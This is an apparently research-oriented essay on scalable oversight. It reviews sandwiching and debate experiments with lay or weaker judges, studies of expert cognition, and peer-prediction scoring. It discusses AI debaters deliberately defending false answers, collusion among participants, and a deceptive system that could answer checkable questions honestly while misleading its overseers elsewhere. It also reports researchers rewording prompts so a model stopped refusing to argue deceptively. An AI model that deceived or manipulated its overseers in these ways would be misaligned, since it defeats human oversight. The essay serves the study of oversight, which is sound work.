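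Yet the same untrained models did benefit from debate when a text was hidden, so lack of training can't be the whole explanation unless training matters more for reasoning than for quotations. It might, because matching a quotation to an answer is close to ordinary reading, whereas checking a derivation requires the judge to follow each step. Two other results are mild evidence against training helping. Choosing the best of four arguments, a crude substitute for training, did not make judges more accurate, and neither did holding three rounds instead of one. If pointing out an opponent's mistakes helped the judge, the later rounds should have improved accuracy.

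When Kenton and colleagues prompted judges to reason step by step before deciding, accuracy tended to fall or stay the same. They suspect that a weak judge then relies on its own reasoning over better reasoning from the debaters. If so, the judge, like the accountant with the medical file, needs some skill to recognise whose reasoning is better.

In the study, success with a hidden text did not carry over reliably to tasks without one, even though the debaters, the judges and most of the procedure stayed the same. Debate may still be able to overcome an expertise gap, since the study tested one generation of models, with no human judges, and the models' weaknesses may not resemble those of a person from another field. A weak model may remember the relevant textbook chapter and fail to apply it, while a physicist who has never read the chapter might apply it well after one explanation.

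### When models outscore the experts

Debaters no longer need an expert's notes to answer most of these questions. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, a score of 96.3 per cent. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, updated on 1 September 2026, put Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first among the models it had tested, at 95.45 per cent, with GPT-5.6 Sol a quarter of a point behind. Vals AI has stopped testing new models on these questions because scores are now so close to the maximum that the test can hardly separate strong models. Small differences between published scores mean little in any case, since developers' scores for seven older models differ from those of the research organisation Epoch AI by up to 2.8 points.

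Artificial Analysis lists human scores of 65 and 34 per cent beside these results, but *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* attributes those figures to the full set of 448 questions. Diamond includes only questions that two experts answered correctly. New experts would probably miss some, but comparing 96 with 65 per cent exaggerates the models' lead over specialists.

Saturation still undermines sandwiching, which needs a model that is better than the judge and worse than the expert. GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3 per cent, so it gets about seven of the 198 questions wrong. A judge who copies its answers will make the same mistakes, so even a perfect oversight method could beat copying by only about seven questions. An actual method might catch two or three of them, which would be nearly impossible to distinguish from luck.

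Researchers can still assign a strong model the wrong answer to defend and see whether a judge detects the deception. But this doesn't test whether the judge would catch the errors the model makes on its own, which may cluster on questions where the wrong answer looks right to almost everyone.

Researchers can also use weaker models as debaters, since an older system that scores 50 or 60 per cent makes plenty of mistakes of its own. But the results then apply to debaters much less capable than the models people need to oversee. The judges must be weak too. Gemini 3.8 Flash already scores 95.3 per cent, only one point below GPT-6 Astra, so pairing the two on these questions would create almost no gap. Researchers can no longer assume that a smaller or cheaper model lacks the relevant knowledge. Carro and colleagues instead measure each judge's accuracy on the relevant sub-topics before the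 debate begins.

Human judges from other fields still have a large gap to overcome, and the answer key remains usable because it doesn't depend on experts outperforming the model. Researchers could also make the specialists the judges, to test whether debate helps a chemist oversee a model that knows more chemistry than she does. This would be closer to the eventual problem than the original sandwiching setup, in which experts always know more than the model. It would work only for questions that someone has already answered. The full collection would suit it better than Diamond, which excludes questions that its experts got wrong.

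## How well do lay people judge expert work with an AI's help?

Lay judges are a cleaner test of an expertise gap than weaker language models, which may have been trained on the relevant textbooks. Few experiments have asked lay people to judge expert work. The earliest let them question a chatbot, which is simpler than debate.

### Exam questions and stories with a chatbot

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues recruited ten people for the first sandwiching experiment and split them into two groups. One group answered four-option questions from MMLU, many of which come from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. These participants were mostly held back by a lack of knowledge. The other group had only five minutes with a QuALITY story that would have taken 15 to 30 minutes to read. Both groups could question an assistant from the AI company Anthropic, but they could not search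 the web.

Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and a different 100 without it. Bowman and colleagues then excluded one person from each group, because these two did far better unaided than the other four. The one excluded from the exam group scored 84 per cent, against 57 for the others, and the one excluded from the story group scored 89, against 49. Both also beat the model, whereas sandwiching needs judges who do worse than the model on their own. Bowman and colleagues concede that excluding them makes it harder to notice cases where the assistant doesn't help.

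| Who answered | Exam questions (% right) | Stories in five minutes (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Four people alone, combined vote | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, best of 20 attempts at step-by-step reasoning | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the model, combined vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts or untimed readers (earlier estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

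On both tasks, people with the assistant scored higher than the model and higher than they did unaided. The assistant closed more of the gap when people lacked time than when they lacked knowledge. On the stories, the combined vote rose from 50 to 86 per cent, about four-fifths of the way to the score of untimed readers. On the exam questions, it rose from 66 to 78 per cent, half of the way to 90. The 90 is only a guess by MMLU's makers at what a panel of specialists would score.

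The participants' notes suggest a reason. People with a story asked the assistant for a quotation and then found it in the text, or searched for an unusual term the assistant had mentioned, such as "radium gun". People with exam questions had no text to check its answers against. They asked for facts and definitions before asking about the whole question. They also asked whether each option was true or false, clearing the conversation between questions. These methods can reveal when a model contradicts itself but not when it repeats the same falsehood every time.

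The exam group also became overconfident with the assistant. Their average confidence rose from 54 to 80 per cent, while their accuracy rose only from 57 to 75 per cent. Confidence in the combined vote's answer was close to 100 per cent on 84 questions, and about 16 of those answers were wrong. In the story group, average confidence with the assistant was 75 per cent, close to the accuracy of 77 per cent.

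Bowman and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after each question, which nobody could do for the overseer of a superhuman system. This feedback seems to have taught them little, since their accuracy improved by less than one point between the first and second halves of their work with the assistant.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

A person can outscore a model without ever catching it in a mistake, by answering the questions they know and accepting the model's answers to the others. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants did this, and that it partly explains the result on the exam questions.

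Participants could have got most of the way to their assisted score of 75.4 with no skill at judging the model, by using its answers whenever they didn't know their own. As a rough calculation, suppose a participant knows the answers to 43 of 100 questions and guesses at the other 57. With four options, about 14 guesses will be right, for a total of 57, which is what participants scored alone. If she instead uses the model's answers to those 57 questions, and the model is right 57 per cent of the time, about 33 will be right and her total rises to 76. This estimate is generous because it assumes that the model does as well on the questions she doesn't know as on the rest, when both of them probably struggle with obscure ones.

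Recchia and colleagues found signs of this in conversation length. Participants who answered an exam question correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong. In a second set of data from the original researchers, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examination had been exposing the model's errors, longer conversations might have led to correct answers more often. But this is weak evidence, since people ask more about hard questions and also get more of them wrong.

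On the stories, where participants had a text to check the model against, the number of messages made no difference. Recchia and colleagues accept that their explanation does not account for the gain there.

Answering what you know and deferring to the model on the rest becomes less useful as models improve, because it works only if the judge knows things that the model doesn't. Once the model can answer the same 43 questions, answering them herself no longer raises the judge's score above the model's. Bowman and colleagues' result also didn't fit the general pattern of the period. A review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, which Recchia and colleagues cite, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, especially when the AI was the better one.

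### Law, medicine and Lojban

For their first study, Recchia and colleagues chose topics that participants were unlikely to know. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four two-option questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language with very few speakers.

Participants could question OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (one passage of the paper says GPT-4) but could not use outside sources. The researchers had asked the model every question beforehand, and they gave each participant three questions it had answered correctly and one it had got wrong. Participants knew only that the model was usually right. Anyone who copied its original answers would have scored 75 per cent.

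Participants were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 71 per cent after talking to the model. They learned a good deal from it, but they would have been right significantly more often if they had copied its answers.

Participants caught some of the model's errors. Each faced one question that the model had originally got wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly. In 20 cases the model gave the correct answer this time, so there was no error to catch. In another 40, participants drew out contradictions, pieced the answer together from the model's replies, or did both. The rest included accidental clicks and lucky guesses. But an overall score of 71 per cent means that participants also rejected roughly 100 of the 576 answers that the model had got right, so they lost more correct answers by doubting the model than they gained.

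Half of the participants first read two arguments from the model, one for each answer, in effect a single-round debate. This group scored 73 per cent and the other group 69, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But when the model's original answer was wrong, people who had read both arguments were right more often. Kenton and colleagues had seen the same pattern in open debate.

Besides lacking training, the participants spent a median of only about seven minutes on each question and couldn't look up a rule of law or a Lojban word. A lawyer without reference books would also have had trouble with some of these questions, so the study mixes an expertise gap with an information gap.

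### Twenty minutes of research

Recchia and colleagues' second study gave people more time and access to the web. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, again on law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, participants made a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then searched online for about 20 minutes without any AI tools. Half of them also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4 to help them test its answer. GPT-4 was right on 75 per cent of the questions.

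The people with the list scored 73 per cent and the others scored 74, so neither group did better than they would have by copying the AI's answers. Another ten people, who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer, also scored 73 per cent.

The research raised participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer when the answer was right and, to a lesser extent, when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. They suspect that participants became surer of the conclusion whenever they confirmed any of the claims behind it.

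Suppose GPT-4's answer to a legal question is that a promise isn't binding because each side of a contract must receive some benefit. A lay participant looks up the rule, finds it on three legal websites, and feels reassured. A lawyer would agree about the rule but notice that the facts fall under an exception. The participant didn't know about the exception, so he had no reason to search for it.

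GPT-4's lists were supposed to supply such reasons. Specialists who reviewed them thought that only about 40 per cent of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert's research somewhere useful. Every list for a wrong answer contained at least one suggestion that might, but a participant would have needed some expertise to pick it out. The lists may also have distracted people, since participants who had them in the first wave did slightly worse than those who didn't. That difference disappeared in the second wave, when participants could earn 15 dollars for each correct answer and were allowed to spend longer, though few did.

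Participants who saw GPT-4's answer had similar scores, with a standard deviation of only four to six percentage points, as one would expect if most of them were largely following the same source. The scores of the ten who worked without AI varied far more. Two scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than anyone in the main study, and two others scored 50 and 58. Ten people are too few to show that GPT-4's answer kept the others from scoring higher, but some of Bowman and colleagues' participants had already worried about this effect. They asked the assistant for facts first so that a wrong answer wouldn't bias their thinking.

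Overseers will often be unable to take that precaution. Recchia and colleagues point out that someone evaluating a powerful model may already know or be able to guess its answer, and may assume from its record that it is competent. The bias then sets in before any debate begins.

The two best researchers evidently had a method that worked, and Recchia and colleagues tried to teach it to GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. They fine-tuned the model on 72 records of how these two had searched, then had it produce similar records for 362 new questions. It did no better with these records than when it answered the questions directly. Perhaps the records didn't contain what made the two researchers good at the task, or perhaps a model that can't search the web gains little from imitating someone who does.

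Of the study's 116 participants, 16 reported professional experience in medicine and 10 in law. Neither kind of experience had a clear effect on the results, but the analysis pooled the questions on all topics, including surgery and Lojban, so a lawyer's advantage on the legal questions could easily have gone undetected.

This study comes closer than the first to isolating an expertise gap. Participants could look up the relevant facts, and a bonus gave some of them a reason to try hard. After 16 hours of research, they still did no better than they would have by copying GPT-4.

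### Non-programmers judging code

A group at New York University tried to create a much wider gap because it wanted evidence about systems that understand things no human expert does. It recruited judges who knew nothing about programming and gave them questions about code. Each question showed a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and the judge had to choose the output the function would produce. The answer key is reliable because it can be checked by running the function.

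Language models argued for the outputs in debates and standard consultancies. The judges also had a search engine but opened less than one website per question on average.

The group ran two pilots. In each, five judges saw two debates and two consultancies apiece, so each pilot had only ten of each. The first pilot used fairly easy problems, with GPT-4 Turbo as the advocate. The second used problems at the level of a job interview, with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus as the advocate.

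After the second pilot, the researchers dropped the project in that form. On the easy problems, they couldn't get the models to argue competently for the wrong output. On the harder ones, the models made too many mistakes on both sides, so the honest advocate was also unreliable. Claude 3 Opus refused to help whenever the instructions hinted at deception, so the researchers had to remove every explicit request to mislead the judge. They also tried giving each advocate a record of how the function's variables change at each step, altered where necessary to fit the wrong output. The arguments improved slightly but still contained obvious mistakes.

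The judges' high scores in the consultancies were the main sign of a problem. If a single advocate argues as skilfully for a wrong output as for a right one, a judge who can't read code at all can't tell which she is hearing. She should score about 50 per cent, whether she believes the advocate or guesses at random. The high scores therefore mean that judges could detect when some advocates were arguing for wrong outputs. Those advocates may have contradicted themselves or made arithmetic mistakes that any adult could spot.

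Catching a clumsy liar doesn't show that a judge can oversee a skilled one. It also leaves nothing for a second debater to expose, whereas the human consultants in Michael and colleagues' story experiment had often fooled the judge. The New York group therefore treated its pilots as an invalid test rather than as evidence against debate.

The group thought that others might be able to run the experiment properly, particularly AI companies that have versions of their models without the usual training against harmful requests. One reader of the group's write-up was puzzled by how little the judges had searched and suggested that they ask both debaters what to look up. Similar lists from GPT-4 did not help Recchia and colleagues' participants, but a list from two opponents might work better, since one of them has an incentive to name the source that would expose the other.

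### Debates about unfamiliar technologies

By 2026 more capable advocates were available, and Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5, a later Anthropic model, to argue about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. These included supersonic aircraft and mirror life, which means organisms made of molecules that are mirror images of the ones in nature. They wrote ten pairs of statements about each development, with one true and one false statement in every pair.

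Each false statement follows from a broader false belief. A person who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will probably also accept that American policy in the 1970s merely supported exploratory research into them. The paired true statement is that the policy restricted an existing market. Carro and colleagues arranged for about half the judges to start with the correct broader belief and about half with the false one. They adapted this idea from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which covers claims about COVID-19 and climate change, where people already hold strong views.

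Each judge chose a statement, read a debate in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words, and then chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.028). In consultancy, accuracy went from 51.25 to 48.75 per cent, but judges became more confident.

The result is encouraging but smaller than it first appears. Judges chose between two options, so guessing would have scored about 50 per cent. The debate judges happened to start well below that and finished 7.6 points above it. They finished only nine points ahead of the consultancy judges, a difference that could easily be chance because the study collected just 507 human decisions across five conditions, or about a hundred per condition. When Carro and colleagues asked about a different but related statement after the debate, judges scored 58.4 per cent, which is not significantly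 better than guessing.

Carro and colleagues also combined several judges' answers after the debate, giving more weight to the more confident ones. The combined answers were right 65.3 per cent of the time, compared with 45.8 per cent before the debate. Letting the judges discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy. When the researchers kept only individual judgments made with a confidence of 75 or more out of 100, accuracy rose from 61.3 to 74 per cent. This is compatible with Recchia and colleagues' finding that research made people surer of wrong answers, because people can become too confident in general while their most confident answers remain their most accurate.

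Even 65 per cent is low compared with the scores of the weaker commercial models in the study, which chose correctly 85 to 93 per cent of the time before seeing any debate. A judge who asked one of these models for the answer would have done far better than one who read a debate between two copies of a stronger model. Debate is meant for situations in which nobody can safely trust a model's direct answer, but the comparison shows that much of the available knowledge did not reach the judges.

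These judges mostly lacked facts. Someone who is wrong about supersonic aircraft still knows what an aircraft is, what a market is and what it means for a government to restrict one. If she learns that airlines once flew passengers faster than sound, she can work out which statement is true. Mirror life requires a new concept, but a sentence or two can explain it well enough for a judge to follow an argument about its risks. Carro and colleagues say their questions are hard because of their content and do not require many steps of reasoning. They also wrote the statements without having specialists verify them.

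However, these judges faced more than the simple information gap in the story debates. They had no verified quotations from a hidden text, so they had to decide which side's account of the facts to believe. About half also had to give up a mistaken belief, which judges of an invented story never have to do. Carro and colleagues suspect that debate helps less with correcting mistaken beliefs than with supplying information. Their study is good evidence that debate can help some people who have the wrong facts, even when they can't verify the right ones. It doesn't show whether debate could help the layman with the contract recognise a legal exception.

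### Deference, checking and a persuasive wrong advocate

Deferring to a model that is right three times out of four is sensible for a lay person who only wants the answer, but it is useless as oversight because it catches none of the model's mistakes. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which a method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model as the consultant. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, including Recchia, have since examined how far debate can serve as oversight, in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (2026).

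People checked the model's claims best when they could compare them with something they understood. Readers could find a quotation in the story, and participants without the text could at least notice when the model contradicted itself. Web research gave people real sources on law and surgery, but they couldn't tell from it which sources mattered.

A score for right and wrong answers doesn't show how the judge reached them. In a two-option test, a participant may reject a bad answer because she found the error, disliked the style, or guessed. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia et al., 2025) could be used to separate these cases. It contains flawed reasoning in which experts have marked the errors, on subjects including medicine and Lojban. Researchers could ask a judge to point to the faulty step and give her no credit for a correct verdict with the wrong reason. They also wouldn't need to get a model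 to produce deceptive answers, because the flawed answers already exist. But the judge can't question a written answer or hear a reply to her objections, so this test is easier than one against a model that argues to win.

Carro and colleagues seem to have used a consultant that argued for false statements more convincingly than the New York group's did. Their consultancy judges scored close to 50 per cent, as expected if the consultant argued equally well for true and false statements, but judges who ignored the consultant would have scored the same. Carro and colleagues had required each debater to follow one consistent line of argument, to keep the false side from conceding.

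None of these experiments combined a skilled liar with judges who lacked the relevant training. The code pilots had suitable judges but clumsy liars, while the debates about unfamiliar technologies had a capable liar but questions that depended mostly on facts. Recchia and colleagues' study came closest. Its participants lacked legal and medical training, and GPT-4's wrong answers could still convince them after 20 minutes of research, even though the answers were not meant to deceive.

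## What does an expert judge have that cannot be looked up?

Long before language models existed, psychologists and philosophers studied why people who can look everything up, like Recchia and colleagues' freelancers, may still judge expert work badly.

### Seeing what kind of problem it is

In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) gave 24 textbook mechanics problems to eight physics doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Participants sorted the problems into groups by how they would solve them. They had no pencil or paper, so they could not work out the solutions first.

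Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average, but they sorted the problems very differently. The undergraduates tended to group problems that involved the same objects. Seven of the eight paired two problems about blocks on inclined planes. Six of the eight doctoral students paired one of those problems with a problem about a spring, because conservation of energy solves both. The doctoral students also took longer, at 45 seconds per problem compared with 30, perhaps because they had to analyse each problem further before placing it.

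Chi and colleagues then wrote 20 problems in which the objects and the principles varied separately. In one pair, a man lowers himself to the ground on a rope that runs over a pulley to a lighter block. The two versions are worded identically except that the solver must find the tension in the rope in one and the man's speed when he lands in the other. The researchers classed the first as a force problem and the second as an energy problem. One undergraduate made a pile he described as "Always a block of some mass hanging down", which mixed force and energy problems. He also filed two problems under conservation of energy because they mentioned energy, although the main principle in both was conservation of momentum.

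The researchers had worded those two problems to mislead anyone who relied on surface features. A dishonest debater could mislead a judge in the same way, by describing a case in the vocabulary of the wrong principle. The judge might then read the textbook chapter on energy carefully without ever opening the chapter she needs.

In another test, eight novices and eight experts circled the words that helped them decide how hard a problem was. The experts circled fewer words, nearly all of which novices had circled too. The groups differed in what they inferred from the words. Two physics teachers explained their choice of method by citing features such as a "before and after situation" or the absence of external forces, which they often had to infer. One of them apparently saw a before and an after in a sentence about a girl on a merry-go-round throwing a rock. Two undergraduates cited friction,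 pulleys and springs, which the problems mention by name.

Unlike the judges in the story debates, these novices had already found the right words but could not use them, so a debater who highlighted the decisive sentence would have helped them little.

Some of what the novices lacked can be found in textbooks. Chi and colleagues asked two experts and two novices to talk about several types of problem for three minutes each. On inclined planes, the novices mostly listed quantities to find, such as the angle or the mass of the block. The experts gave methods and the conditions for using them: if the plane is smooth, use conservation of energy, and if it is rough, allow for the work done by friction. A novice could look up these rules, but she has to know that the condition matters before she will look for it. She must also recognise when it holds, which is harder if the problem doesn't mention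 it.

The later studies involved very few people, and even the first had only eight in each group. Mason and Singh, in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, repeated the sorting task with three introductory classes and reported findings that contrast with those of Chi and colleagues. In *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, they tested more than a hundred students in each class and described sorting by principle as only one of several indirect measures of expertise. Beginners may therefore vary more than a sample of eight undergraduates could show.

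### Knowledge that its holder cannot put into words

The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we know more than we can tell. For example, we can pick out a familiar face in a crowd without being able to explain how. The term "tacit knowledge", which includes tacit skill, comes from this argument.

Polanyi's best-known medical example, in *Personal Knowledge* (1958), is a student learning to read chest X-rays. From the first day the student can look at the pictures and hear the radiologist's commentary, but he sees only a heart, some ribs and a few blotches, and the radiologist seems to be describing things that aren't there. After weeks of looking at new pictures while specialists talk about them, he begins to see the lungs, and later the signs of disease.

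A lay judge of a debate about a scan would be in the student's position on that first day. One debater says that a shadow has the ragged edge typical of a tumour, and the other says that the edge is smooth. Both can point to the exact spot, and the judge still can't tell which description fits. The honest debater may have nothing more to offer, because the evidence is what an expert sees in the scan.

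People disagree about how much expertise is tacit in this sense. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, claim that much of it can be turned into written standards. Their company, Forum AI, spent several hundred hours interviewing specialists in various fields. Abstract principles alone were not enough, so the interviewers asked the specialists to assess particular AI outputs and probed what had led them to each judgment. A small team turned the interviews into rating criteria, which other specialists applied to new cases.

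The company first tested the method on AI answers about the news. Specialists' ratings of neutrality had an agreement score of 0.72, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model using the standards matched the specialists' consensus with an F1 score of 0.86. (F1 combines the share of a judge's positive labels that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds, and has a maximum of 1.) On source quality, models calibrated this way did better than leading uncalibrated models on every measure.

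This is reasonable evidence that experts can put more into words than they do unprompted, though it comes from a company with an interest in the result. The people who applied the standards were specialists, so their agreement doesn't show that a lay person could apply them. The neutrality of a news answer is also easier to describe than the edge of a shadow on a scan.

### Talking about the work without being able to do it

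A judge may not need every skill of the people she judges. The sociologist Harry Collins began a long study of gravitational-wave physicists in the mid-1990s, and after a few years he was arguing with them about technical questions. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) call this ability interactional expertise, meaning fluency in the language of a specialist group, and distinguish it from contributory expertise, the ability to do the group's work.

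Collins and Evans hold that a person can understand a practice completely by spending enough time among people who talk about it, without ever taking part. She won't learn to do the work, but her technical judgments may be as good as a practitioner's. They think that peer review and the management of technical projects depend on this ability, and that it explains how people who have never played a sport can coach it.

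Researchers test this idea with the imitation game, a relative of the Turing test. Someone with the relevant experience questions a real practitioner and a pretender, and tries to tell from their answers which is which. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) reports that, in one version, people could not distinguish colour-blind speakers from those with normal sight by talking to them about colour. Colour-blind people have heard others talk about colour all their lives. *Experiments with interactional expertise* reports more generally that people immersed in a group's language could not be told apart from its full members, while people without that immersion could.

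Collins passed as a gravitational-wave physicist after nearly a decade in the field. The conditions helped him. The organisers banned mathematical questions and removed signs of personal style from the answers, so the judges had to concentrate on the substance.

An argument Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of the gravitational-wave project LIGO, better shows what such fluency can do for a judge. Barish maintained that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the necessary level, and that the full detector would gain the rest of the required sensitivity by being a hundred times longer. Collins expected most readers of his account to find this decisive. He responded by asking whether the prototype had used power recycling, a configuration the full detector would need to have enough light. It had not, so the full detector might have sources of noise that the prototype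 had never revealed. Barish agreed that it might, though he regarded such noise as a technical nuisance that hard work would remove.

Collins had help, since he was pressing a case first made by a dissenting LIGO scientist. But he knew which question to ask, and a newcomer with the same documents probably would not have known. Collins and Evans also warn that a clear account of a science can make readers feel that they understand it when they don't. This warning applies directly to debate, because debaters compete to give the judge clear accounts.

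The imitation game measures whether someone sounds like an expert, not whether she can tell which of two experts is right. When Collins later tried to use his knowledge of physics to work out some principles of data analysis, he got into another heated argument with the physicists, and he and Evans now call the attempt futile. Fluency is also weaker evidence of understanding in a language model, which learns from vast amounts of specialist writing. Still, if Collins and Evans are right, an organisation could train overseers without first teaching them to do the specialists' work, by having them talk with specialists for years, which is far more contact than three rounds of debate provide.

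### Choosing between two experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) examines what he calls the novice/2-expert problem, in which someone must decide which of two disagreeing specialists to believe but cannot rely on her own opinions about the subject. A juror faces this problem when expert witnesses contradict each other, and so does a lay judge in a debate.

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only specialists can tell whether it is true, and exoteric if the novice can check it. A novice may not understand an esoteric statement, or she may understand it but have no way to test it. An AI assistant that explains technical terms lets her understand the statement but doesn't help her test it.

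She does have some indirect evidence, and Goldman discusses five kinds. One is how the experts argue. If one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves objections unanswered, the novice can infer that the first probably knows more, even if she can't assess the rebuttals. Goldman warns against giving much weight to speed and smoothness, because a well-coached witness can have both. An advocate trained to win a judge's approval would learn to be smooth and to answer every objection, so this evidence loses most of its value if the judge can't tell a real rebuttal from an empty one.

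The novice can also ask how many other experts agree with each side. Suppose that an expert endorses a certain kind of claim 80 per cent of the time when it is true and 20 per cent of the time when it is false. His endorsement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by four, so a novice who began at 50 per cent should move to 80. For a second expert, Y, who agrees with the first, X, the odds change by a further factor of

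P(Y endorses | X endorses, claim true) / P(Y endorses | X endorses, claim false)

If Y judged the matter independently and is equally reliable, this factor is also four, and the novice should move to about 94 per cent. If Y repeats whatever X says, the factor is one and she should stay at 80 per cent. Goldman concludes that a thousand followers of a guru add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. The philosopher David Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that this principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's agreement could be informative if he had chosen carefully whom to follow. But agreement between copies of one language model involves no such choice, and an advocate could easily produce a thousand copies that agree.

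Credentials and other specialists' opinions of the two experts are a third kind of evidence, and they too depend on those specialists being independent and competent. The experts' interests are a fourth. Goldman cites a review of research on cancer drugs in which 38 per cent of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Looking at interests helps only when one expert has more reason to mislead than the other.

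Goldman thinks past success may be the best evidence of expertise. An ordinary person can't predict an eclipse a century ahead, but people in the right place on the right day can see whether it happens. A forecaster whose predictions keep coming true evidently knows something. But such a record covers only questions whose answers eventually became plain. A deceptive system could answer those accurately and mislead its overseers on the rest.

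The usual form of debate also removes most of these differences between the two sides. If both debaters are copies of one model, they have the same credentials, track record and interest in winning. The judge then has only the arguments to go on, and they are the evidence that training for persuasion affects most directly. Even if arguing well is easier for the honest copy, a novice can't confirm that by watching.

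### Ranking experts by how well they predict each other

Several methods avoid judging the answers altogether. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, ICLR 2026 talk) presents one based on peer prediction, an established idea in the theory of incentives. The method relies on someone with more information being able to work out what a less informed person will say, but not vice versa.

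Suppose Alice and Bob each answer a question and also predict the other's answer. Call their answers A and B, Alice's prediction a, and Bob's prediction b. In its simplest form, the rule ranks Alice above Bob if

a = B and b ≠ A

so that she has predicted him correctly and he has failed to predict her.

Qiu and colleagues illustrate this by asking how many full turns a circle of radius 1 makes when it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is four. The larger circumference is three times the smaller, which makes three the obvious answer, but travelling around a circle adds a turn. If Alice answers four and expects Bob to say three, while Bob answers three and expects Alice to agree, the rule ranks Alice higher. Applying the rule requires no geometry.

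The result depends on the strong assumptions that both people are honest, begin with the same background beliefs and reason perfectly from what they know. Suppose a third person, Carl, has an eccentric theory that the answer is seven, but knows that most people say three. He predicts Bob's answer correctly and Bob doesn't predict his, so the rule ranks Carl above Bob although both are wrong. Anyone who knows the standard view and rejects it for bad reasons has the same advantage.

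Lying is an even easier way to beat the rule. If Alice earns a reward for predicting Bob and for being hard to predict, she can predict him honestly and give a random answer of her own. Qiu and colleagues therefore propose asking only for answers, and having other participants judge how informative each answer is. In simplified form, a participant's score is

score(a) = Σ P_c(b | a)

where P_c(b | a) is the probability that participant c gives to b's answer after seeing a's, added up over every b and c. An answer scores well if it helps the others predict what everyone else will say.

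If Alice knows something that nobody else knows, revealing it won't help anyone predict the others, so she gains nothing by sharing it. This seriously limits the method's use in overseeing a system that knows more than everybody else. The participants might also collude. Qiu and colleagues suggest using a large and varied group, possibly including people, so that Alice can never be sure that she alone knows something and collusion becomes harder. They describe these remedies as closer to heuristics than to robust solutions. In their talk, they leave open how the method compares with debate.

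### What a short answer with a fixed key measures

The question about the rolling circle appeared in the 1982 SAT, the American university entrance test, and its setter got the answer wrong. A candidate who knew the right answer could not have shown it by matching the answer key. Such errors are rare in a well-checked test, but they are most likely on questions where the obvious answer is wrong, and those questions also best separate experts from everyone else.

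Multiple-choice questions measure a good deal of expertise. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs in a field and can apply them to new questions, and a good science question requires both. The candidate often also has to identify the underlying principle, since a person who treats a momentum problem as an energy problem will usually pick the wrong option.

The format makes some of the expert's work unnecessary. An engineer with a real machine must decide for herself what to leave out of her analysis, but a student doesn't have to when the textbook problem includes an instruction to neglect friction. The format also makes it easier to be right by luck. Goldman points out that a doctor choosing among tens of thousands of medicines is unlikely to guess the right one, whereas a judge guessing between two options will be right half the time.

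Scoring judges against a fixed answer key also gives no credit for the kind of knowledge Collins showed in his argument with Barish. He showed it by asking a question that exposed a gap in an expert's case, not by giving an answer. A debate judge could have that ability and still choose the wrong option because the debater being questioned responded well.

Researchers could test some of these missing skills and still use answer keys. Following Chi and colleagues, they could write pairs of cases with nearly identical wording but different governing rules, such as two contract disputes of which only one falls under an exception. A judge who relied on the wording would give both cases the same verdict and get one wrong. Researchers could also ask judges to sort cases by principle before any debate, which would show how much of the relevant expertise each judge already had. Neither test would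 measure a radiologist's trained perception. Testing that would require real scans and judges who had spent different lengths of time learning to read them.

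## What if a system represents the world in concepts no human has?

Sandwiching excludes questions that depend on concepts no human has, because the experts who supply the answers would need those concepts to work them out. Recruiting better experts allows harder questions but doesn't remove this limit.

A sandwiching test can still include a system that uses superhuman abstractions. A model might sort patients by a category unknown to medicine and name a disease that physicians can confirm. But the physicians reached the diagnosis without the category, so the test covers only cases where nobody needed it. Where the category matters most, physicians have no diagnosis or the wrong one, so researchers will either leave those cases out or grade them incorrectly.

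One reply is that only the judge has to lack the concept. Researchers could ask someone who has never studied mechanics to judge a debate about momentum. She may think a moving body carries a supply of force that gradually runs out, and she will interpret whatever the debaters say in those terms. This preserves an important part of the problem, because she can misunderstand a statement while believing she understands it, and a dishonest debater can exploit that.

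However, teachers have spent centuries finding ways to explain momentum, and a language model can borrow their explanations. No such explanations exist for a concept that no human has. Chess concepts that the program AlphaZero discovered are a better stand-in in this respect, because no teacher had explained them before. People were also able to form the concept of momentum and pass it on, so a test built from such concepts leaves out any that are too large or irregular for people to learn. Finally, a physicist can check a debater's explanation of momentum, but if the concept were new to everyone, a clear but false explanation could pass for a true one.

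### The diamond and the camera

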